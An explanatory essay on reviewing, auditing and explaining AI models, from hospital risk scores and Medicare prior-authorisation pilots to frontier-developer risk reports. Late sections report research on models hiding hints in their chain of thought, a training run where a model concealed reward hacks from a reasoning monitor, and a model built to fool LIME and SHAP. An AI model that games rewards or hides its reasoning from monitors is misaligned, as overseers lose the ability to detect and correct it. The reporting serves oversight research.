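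If the hospital's network were a medical device, the vendor might plan to retrain it each January on the previous three years of admissions. The plan could require the new version to predict at least as well as the old one for every age group. The vendor could also set a minimum fidelity for explanations, so that a version with better predictions but worse explanations wouldn't reach the nurses.

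This scheme is the strictest about what happens after a failure, because the company commits to the test and the consequence of failing it before it has a new model to defend. A separate US rule on health-record software, adopted in 2024, also required developers to maintain information about predictive tools, but it didn't require them to reach agreement with a regulator on the result of each update.

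However, the FDA's plans mainly apply to changes that manufacturers make. If the vendor never retrained its network, it would never have to run the protocol, however much the hospital's patients had changed, so the hospital would still need its scheduled reviews.

### Duties on frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have both kinds of duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework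 must also list any criteria that trigger an update.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer can do this in a model card or system card. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they give the office. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

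The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks promise to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months. For their most capable models on the market, they also promise to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

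Signatories to the Code can't wait for the scheduled review date if they learn that their reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. If the cause is a change they are making, they must update the report before releasing it. They must also keep their technical documentation current and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator could read the version that someone relied on.

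These duties cover catastrophic or systemic risks, and a developer could meet them without testing the fidelity of any explanation. They also leave much of the judgement to developers, who write their own frameworks and decide, at least at first, whether a change is large enough to count.

Anthropic reports on the risks from its models more than once a year. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes rules on the timing, contents, redaction and external review of these reports. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the reports come out every three to six months, and the August edition is 186 pages long. That edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on changes to the policy since the previous edition, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical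 weapons. Without this section, a reader might mistake a change in a threshold for a change in the model.

In the August edition, Anthropic corrected its earlier work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" in February to "low". The company also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. That gap was already about nine months old when the February report came out, so a scheduled review can still miss an existing problem.

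In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcome these reports but point out that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. On balance, the researchers would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. They also worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

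### METR reviews the August report

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, has reviewed several sections of these reports. In its first review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR considered the report's own evidence inadequate, but agreed, based on evidence from elsewhere, that the models covered in February were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

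A more important question in the August report was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If models help build their successors, there may be less time to find and fix problems. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

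Anthropic's public report put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

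In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that describing the factor as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

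The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that, for the period up to October, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9, and that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The public wording still mattered, because it suggested that the company was below a threshold it might already have passed. The company could have avoided this by publishing the range and stating in advance what it would do if the range included the threshold. The hospital should make the same decision about its 90 per cent threshold. It might require the whole range to be above 90 before nurses can rely on the explanations.

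In the same week, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It looked to Cotra as if the company had already met it.

This is a fairly good example of an outside check on a scheduled document, but readers can't verify most of what METR relied on. In its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also relied heavily on access to an existing, more candid internal version. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to notice the problem.

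Access can vary even between reviews of the same report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board, has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Besides naming the reviewer, the record should therefore state what the reviewer saw, who chose the reviewer and who could remove findings before publication.

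### How often to review

The speed of AI progress gives one way to think about intervals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. They found that on METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. Over an interval of *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

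2^(*t* / 3.6)

If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12 / 3.6), or about 10, between yearly reviews. The factor is about 3.2 between six-monthly reviews and about 1.8 between quarterly ones. If the best model could complete a two-hour task at one yearly review, the best model at the next would probably manage a task of about 20 hours.

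A developer can use this trend to set a deadline for review. Suppose its safety case depends on its models being unable to do 20 hours of skilled software work unaided, and its best model currently manages five hours. The horizon would have to double twice to reach that limit, which would take about 7.2 months on this trend. A yearly review would come almost five months too late. Quarterly reviews would give the developer two chances to act before then, although the trend could speed up.

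Time horizons grow mostly because developers build new models. Any one model stays much the same unless someone retrains it or gives it better tools, so the calculation doesn't mean that every model needs a quarterly review. Review dates for the hospital's network should depend on how quickly its patients, records and software change, which the hospital can measure.

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the risk, or explanations that are ten times less faithful. METR's time horizon mainly covers tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do less well at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, though newer models came closer than those from a year earlier.

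The trend makes event reviews more important for frontier developers, since the biggest changes come with new models. A developer that reviewed its documentation on the day a model became available to most employees would catch changes that outsiders couldn't yet see. Brinsa picks out that day as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. The review shouldn't wait for public release, because staff may already have used the model for months by then, and Anthropic had no plans to release one of the models in its August report.

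Thorough reviews also take time. The August report covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. METR's review followed on 5 November, almost four months after the cut-off, which was long enough for the time horizon to double. METR had access to the company's data for 11 weeks of that time, so a full review every quarter would leave the evaluators about two weeks between reviews. A developer could instead check a few measurements each quarter, test every new model before staff begin to use it widely, and bring in outside evaluators for a deeper review once or twice a year.

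## The case for testing and outside audit

METR could correct Anthropic's public account of its progress because it had seen evidence from inside the company. People who favour testing and outside audit want a similar check on any model that affects people's lives. They point out that a nurse can follow every step of a useless score, and that a vendor can write an honest model card for a network that predicts badly. They want the hospital to check how many returning patients the network identifies in a group the vendor has never seen, and whether using it keeps anyone healthier.

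### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical version of this argument in his 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although researchers aren't sure why it steadies patients' moods. We accept these treatments because people have tested their effects. London concluded that it makes little sense to prefer an explainable model to a more accurate one when medicine doesn't require its own treatments to be explainable.

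London also thought that a good explanation offers little reassurance in medicine, because medical theories are so often incomplete or wrong. For example, doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. In 1991, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so a doctor could have truthfully explained how they worked while prescribing a treatment that more than doubled the patient's risk of death.

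None of this justified accepting a vendor's claims without evidence. London wanted regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which someone had shown it to be accurate and reliable.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued that explanation methods could help developers find faults in a model but couldn't justify a decision about one patient. When software labels an X-ray as pneumonia and highlights part of a lung, a doctor is likely to assume that the software found the cloudy patch she would have looked for. The software may instead have responded to the edge of the heart or to a texture that the scanner produced. To justify decisions about patients, Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients.

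Rudin makes much the same criticism of post-hoc explanations and concludes that hospitals should use simpler models. The criticism is also compatible with testing and outside audit, so a hospital still has to find out whether a simpler model would predict as well as a more complex one.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A neural network's good results at one hospital are weaker evidence about how it will perform at another than a drug's would be. Aspirin has the same active ingredient it had fifty years ago, but a hospital's vendor may retrain its network every year. The network also depends on how clerks fill in records, which can differ more between two hospitals than their patients' bodies do.

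A drug trial tests a stated dose for a stated condition. The hospital's network fits this pattern fairly well because it performs one task. A language model that summarises notes, answers patients' questions and drafts letters would need a separate test for each task, and people would soon use it for tasks nobody had tested.

A drug trial shows what happens to patients who take the drug, while a validation study of predictive software usually shows only whether its predictions came true. A score can predict readmissions without significantly reducing them, as happened in Toronto.

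The closest equivalent to a drug trial would randomly assign some patients to care guided by the network and others to care guided by the points table. Such trials are rare. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article by the head of the company Precoh, reports that under 2 per cent of FDA-cleared AI devices have support from randomised trials. Few of these devices have the kind of evidence that justified using aspirin without knowing its mechanism.

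One problem is the number of patients a trial would need. Suppose 12 per cent of the hospital's patients return within 30 days and the network would reduce that to 11. A trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At 300 discharges a month, that would take almost nine years, and the vendor would have replaced the network several times by then. If the network reduced readmissions to 10 per cent, the trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group and would still take more than two years. Several hospitals could share a trial, but they would all have to keep using the same version of the network.

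A cheaper test is to have the network score every patient for a year without showing anyone the scores, so that calls prompted by the network can't distort the results. The hospital would learn how well the network predicts, but not whether using it helps.

London's argument shows that people can reasonably use a treatment without knowing how it works, but that knowledge is still useful. After John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, doctors could see why a drug that relieves pain also damages the stomach. Someone who understood how the network worked might likewise predict for which patients it would fail.

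### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a medical model concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sold a model meant to warn hospitals which patients were developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported a C statistic between 0.76 and 0.83, but independent researchers had published very little about the model.

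In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's C statistic was 0.63, far closer to 0.5, the value expected by chance, than the figures from Epic, its developer.

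At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67 per cent of all sepsis cases. It did catch 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the patients a warning could have helped most.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began, since a later warning is of little use. When they included scores from the next three hours, the C statistic rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. A developer can therefore publish a reproducible figure that still misleads a hospital about what it is buying.

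The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so a person with the formula could have followed its arithmetic. But they would still have had to count cases to learn that the model missed two-thirds of them.

The study covered one university health system, and Epic objected that it ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't show how the current version performs, but the case does show how long a widely used model can go without a serious outside test.

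### Checking Medicare's AI pilot

Wong and colleagues tested predictions against past records, but the US government has been checking a different kind of system while it is in use. Since 1 January 2026, patients in six states who have traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Under this pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), six private companies use AI to help review the requests. The companies can earn up to 20 per cent of the savings from care they refuse, according to *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), from a lawsuit for records about the pilot by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

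In October 2026 EFF published more than 800 pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, present as evidence for stricter legal limits on automated decisions by government. They include letters from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, to four of the six companies. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what the agency had found by March:

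| Company | State | What CMS found |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three |
| Zyter | Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and the pattern of denials raised questions about whether the company was following the rules |
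| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal still wasn't working a month after the original deadline |

CMS found the delays by following up complaints and comparing what the companies did with what they had agreed to do. Neither an explanation of the software nor a model card written before the launch would have revealed any of them. Genzeon took responsibility and reported that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and denied that its technical problems had affected clinical reviews.

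The letters don't show whether the companies refused the right requests, and Hanson notes that they don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. Earlier records, which EFF released in September, contain complaints from doctors about patients waiting in pain, and one status report includes a request that went unanswered for 83 days. The records also show that poor quality scores reduced a company's pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, which may do little to deter a company that earns money from refusals.

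PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved on first submission, rising to 84 per cent after review by physicians at Cohere Health, the contractor there. The Washington Post had reported these figures by March, and EFF repeated them in its complaint that month, attributing them to officials. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) mistakenly treats them as a discovery from the October records. The figures come from what officials and the contractor told a newspaper, which is weaker evidence than an audit.

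Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first, or about 58 per cent. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains that under the pilot's rules the AI can approve a request but can't refuse one, and a physician must review any request it doesn't approve. The physicians' approvals therefore don't show that the AI was wrong about those 22 requests, some of which may have been hard to judge or short of paperwork.

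EFF's comparison with private Medicare Advantage plans, which approve more than 92 per cent of requests, doesn't show much either. That figure includes partial approvals and covers a wide range of care, while CMS chose the procedures in WISeR because it suspected many were wasteful. An approval rate can also be high because a system isn't working. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, according to records EFF released in September.

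To measure errors, an auditor could draw 100 Texas requests that the AI approved, 100 that a physician approved and 100 that a physician refused. Independent doctors would then judge all 300 without knowing the original decisions. The first group matters because the rules require a clinician to review refusals, so a mistaken approval by the AI may go unnoticed.

### Open models that anyone can test

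Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without a lawsuit because anyone can download its learned settings and run it. But they often have very little to test it against. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had some kind of model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety.

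The number of safety-related words in a model card depended mostly on which company had written it. It had almost no relation to downloads, so a developer can't assume that a popular model is well documented. Word counts are a crude measure, since a card that only mentions cybersecurity risks may score the same as one that reports a careful test of them.

Chae and colleagues make a more serious complaint about the safety sections. Many warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe how the model was tested, what went wrong or what misuse defeats its safeguards. Cards also rarely disclose whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. If the hospital used a downloaded model to build a tool for summarising notes, the tool might inherit a fault that testers had already found in the earlier model, and the hospital would have no way of knowing to look for it.

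One proposal would add a safety card that lists the models and artificial data used to build a new model, and describes how its developer shaped its behaviour and how it behaved in realistic attempts at misuse. The template deliberately uses statements that someone can check instead of abstract principles such as explainability.

They also want a standard policy on acceptable uses and a licence that makes it binding. Only 106 of the 500 models came with a use policy. The most common licence, Apache 2.0, grants such broad rights that a separate policy may have no legal force. Their revised version would include the policy in the licence and replace the usual copyright notice with the model card. A developer who downloaded a model would then find it harder to claim ignorance of its limits, though its maker would still struggle to find out what people did with it.

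Chae and colleagues accept that developers will be tempted to disclose selectively. To counter this, they suggest third-party audits, checks by the websites that host models, and shared tests run by the community. Their proposal is mainly for better documentation, but it depends on outsiders to check whether the documentation is accurate.

### What an auditor needs

Supporters of documentation reply that an auditor needs a written claim to test. Epic's published range let hospitals see how far the model fell short of what they had been told, and its recommended cut-offs let Wong and colleagues test the model as a hospital might use it. The researchers could have counted missed cases without a written claim, and missing 67 per cent would have been a bad result whatever Epic had promised. CMS, however, could call Genzeon's letters late only because the company had agreed to a three-day limit.

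American hospitals are about to lose one source of such claims. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, outside validation and update schedule. In October 2026 the federal government finalised a rule that removes this duty from 28 December. While the rule was still a proposal, The Regulatory Review argued that hospitals' buyers and safety committees need these disclosures to compare vendors and audit models in use. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the same 31 items into their contracts so they can still check a vendor's promises against what its tool does.

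Outsiders can often get a developer's claims about a system more easily than the access needed to test them. The Michigan researchers worked at a health system that used Epic's software, so they had both the scores and the patients' outcomes. Researchers without such a position would have had neither. In January, EFF asked CMS for any tests of the WISeR companies' software for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations. It had to sue in March after the legal deadline passed. In September, after receiving about 1,000 pages, EFF still had important questions about how the AI systems worked. Even an invited auditor may have to leave out its best evidence, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

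The hospital has more leverage than most outsiders because it can refuse to buy. It could require the vendor to state how many returning patients the network should find for a given number of calls, and to let an independent statistician test each new version on the hospital's records and publish the results.

Even if an audit finds few errors, patients who were wrongly refused treatment still need to know why. Suppose the audit in Texas found that physicians were right to refuse 98 of the 100 requests. The other two patients would have to appeal to get their treatment, and if their letters were blank, like some of those in Washington, they wouldn't know what to dispute.

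## How much of a model can be explained today

Suppose an audit finds that a company wrongly refused treatment to two patients. Whether the company can tell them the true reason depends on what anyone can find out about its model. The evidence on this comes from a mathematical proof, experiments and a young field of research. The proof applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models not yet built, while the experiments show what happened with particular models, which may since have been replaced. Researchers in the young field may still explain what they have failed to explain so far, perhaps as soon as next year.

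### A theorem about sharing out credit

The vendor's SHAP explanation attributed 6 percentage points of the 78-year-old woman's score to her length of stay. A nurse might take this to mean that a longer stay would have raised the score further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that attributions alone cannot safely support this kind of conclusion.

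The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which here means only that the credits add up correctly:

sum of the credits = this patient's score − average score of a comparison group

The woman's credits pass, because 10 + 8 + 6 − 2 = 22, which equals 34 − 12. The other property is linearity. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input must get the same credit it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

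The proof also requires two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the patient's own value and that some of the comparison group have values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the model is of a type flexible enough to follow almost any curve near the patient and a different one further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, unlike a simple weighted sum.

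A network with a single input, length of stay, is enough to show the problem. Suppose stays of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 days are equally common in the comparison group. The table gives the percentage risk of readmission that four imaginary networks would predict, and the credit SHAP would give to a stay of five days.

| Network | 2 days | 4 days | 5 days | 6 days | 8 days | Average | Credit for 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
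| A | 5 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 5 | 14 | +6 |
| B | 5 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 5 | 14 | +6 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 14 | +6 |
| D | 20 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

One more day in hospital would raise the patient's score under network A, lower it under B and leave it unchanged under C, yet her length of stay gets the same credit under all three. Network D responds to an extra day exactly as A does, but the credit is zero. The credit has to equal the gap between the patient's score and the average, which depends partly on the scores of people who stayed two or eight days. Those scores are unrelated to how one more day would change hers. Linearity extends the problem to networks with 400 inputs, because some of those networks add up curves like these.

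Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any two ways a model might respond to a small change, there are models that respond in those two ways but assign the same credit to their inputs. Whatever rule a nurse uses to tell the two kinds of model apart from the credit, her guaranteed chances of being right about each kind add up to at most 100 per cent, a total she could also get by tossing a coin.

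This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the credits mislead people about every real network. A user who knows something else about the model can do better. If the vendor had built its network so that risk could only rise with length of stay, the nurse would know the direction from the design, not from the credit. But the worst case isn't especially unusual. Bilodeau and colleagues drew curves at random from one very simple family and calculated that the sign of the credit would give the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

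The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, which the vendor's model card entry relies on, because LIME uses only records close to the patient's. Nor does it cover the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at the patient's own values. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change in those values, but it can be wrong about a larger one.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem also leaves a much simpler approach untouched, which is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this takes. Suppose someone wants to know whether the score responds when one input moves by up to δ. If it does respond, by at least ε, then *n* runs at randomly chosen values will detect this with a probability of

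1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)^*n*

where *L* is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change. The test never raises a false alarm. With *L* equal to 1, an input that moves by 5 per cent and an effect of 1 per cent, the formula becomes 1 − 0.6^*n*, so five runs find the effect about 92 per cent of the time.

The number of runs needed rises very quickly when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, which a computer could still manage for a small network. Varying all 400 fields together would be infeasible. The vendor could instead test the fields one at a time, in about 2,000 runs per patient, but it would miss any effect that appears only when two fields change at once.

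### Tests of explanation methods

Researchers doubted these methods well before the theorem. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what a trained image network had learned by replacing its settings with random numbers, then drew its saliency maps again. Any map that reflected the network's learning should have changed drastically. Some methods' maps did, but others still showed much the same picture, mostly the outlines of the objects in the photograph.

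Two years later Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on altered records, which often look unlike those of any real person, and Slack's team built a model that detected the difference. It rated real people by their race and altered records by a harmless factor, so the explanations often named the harmless factor. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The trick would be somewhat harder for the hospital's vendor to use, because its entry compares the surrogate's rating with the network's rating of the patient's real record, and the two would often differ.

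Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave as badly as the theorem allows. They trained ten small networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. One task was to judge from an explanation whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, which is what a refused applicant wants to know. The other was to judge whether the output was sensitive to an input at all, which a developer might need to know to check whether a model relies on the watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment.

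LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on the tables, though none of the methods worked well on images. This is mildly encouraging for the hospital, whose data is a table. But most of the tables had only about ten inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a user can't know in advance whether a method will work on a particular model. A vendor that chose LIME over SHAP because of these results would still have to test LIME on its own network.

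Some later criticism concerns what "important" should mean. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical connection with the outcome but help the model use another input. Suppose a nurse weighs some patients in wheelchairs and records both the total weight and the chair's weight. The chair's weight has no bearing on anyone's health, but a good model would still use it, because it has to subtract it from the total. An explanation that lists "weight of chair" is therefore faithful to the calculation. It would mislead a doctor only if she took it as a fact about heart disease, and the vendor guards against this by stating in its entry that the reasons given may not be causes.

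*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of these methods for drug discovery, warns that SHAP's results also depend on the comparison group and that closely related inputs can swap importance. If the vendor compares the woman with all the hospital's patients, heart failure gets 10 points. If it compares her only with other heart-failure patients, heart failure might get almost none, because everyone in the group has it. Neither score is wrong, but they measure heart failure's effect against different groups, so a stated limit of explanation for SHAP should name the comparison group. The review suggests varying the group to see how much the ranking changes.

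Attribution can still help a developer looking for faults, who can test each suspicious credit directly, but it is a poor basis for telling the woman what she could have changed.

### Written reasoning

A language model can generate a plain-English explanation of its answer, which no attribution method can do. Newer models also generate a series of steps before answering, known as a chain of thought. If those steps were what produced the answer, the problem of explaining language models would be largely solved.

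Asking a language model to explain another model is a separate approach. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* tested it on a model that rates medical texts for rigour. The researchers removed words that an explanation had marked as important and measured how the prediction changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about equally well, but the importance scores from GPT models were unreliable. The GPT models' explanations read well and defined importance sensibly and consistently, but they sometimes gave negative scores to words that had raised the rating.

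Researchers cannot directly compare a model's explanation of itself with its real reasoning, so they look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several signs of unfaithful explanations, including models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Models that think at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

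Another test gives a model a hint and checks whether its written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. They examined cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The rates fell to 20 and 29 per cent with potentially harmful prompts, and disclosure also became rarer as the questions got harder.

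If a model rarely mentions the hints that change its answers, a reader learns little from the absence of a mention. Suppose a hint changes the answer to 20 questions out of 100 and the model mentions it in 5 of those 20 answers. Of the 95 answers that don't mention the hint, 15 still depended on it. When an answer doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint changed it therefore falls only from 20 per cent to about 16.

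The test behind these figures measures only whether a model leaves out one cause that the researchers planted, so the rest of the reasoning may have been accurate. Both models are also old by now. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews tests that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one kind of hint. It also describes faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A vendor therefore can't apply a figure from someone else's multiple-choice test to summaries of patients' notes.

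### How training can spoil written reasoning

An accident at Google shows that developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

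Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks it committed without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

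If the 26 per cent increase applies to the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model had mostly stopped using the penalised words.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it in any production model. The evidence is stronger because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The accident fits Amodei's warning against training a model on the results of its own scans. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

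A fidelity figure for written reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. A model card should state whether the developer rewarded or penalized the reasoning during training, and whether users see the reasoning itself or a summary, since a summary can introduce its own errors. The hospital cannot discover either fact by testing.

### Tracing a model's steps

Researchers who examine a model's internals don't have to rely on its own explanations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to do this with a commercial language model, and it is still a good guide to what such work involves. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

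A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers built a partial stand-in for the model that uses 30 million features instead of neurons. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the next word, removed the parts that mattered little, and grouped similar features together. The stand-in never reproduced the original exactly, so they added the remaining differences to the graph as error terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the part of the model that determines which earlier words it draws on, without explaining how that part works.

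The graph is only a hypothesis about the real model, and the researchers then tested it. In the example Amodei cites, where the model gets from Dallas through Texas to Austin, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story, because they correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. Even in this example, the model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

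Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, the figure isn't a success rate for ordinary use. Even in the successful cases, they write, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was that the model's work was complicated, even in simple situations.

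The work is also slow. A trained researcher could usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. Each graph traces only one step of the output. If the hospital used such a model to write a 300-word discharge letter, explaining every word would take at least 300 hours. The hospital would do better to ask about one or two words, such as a drug dose, and accept that it might not get an answer.

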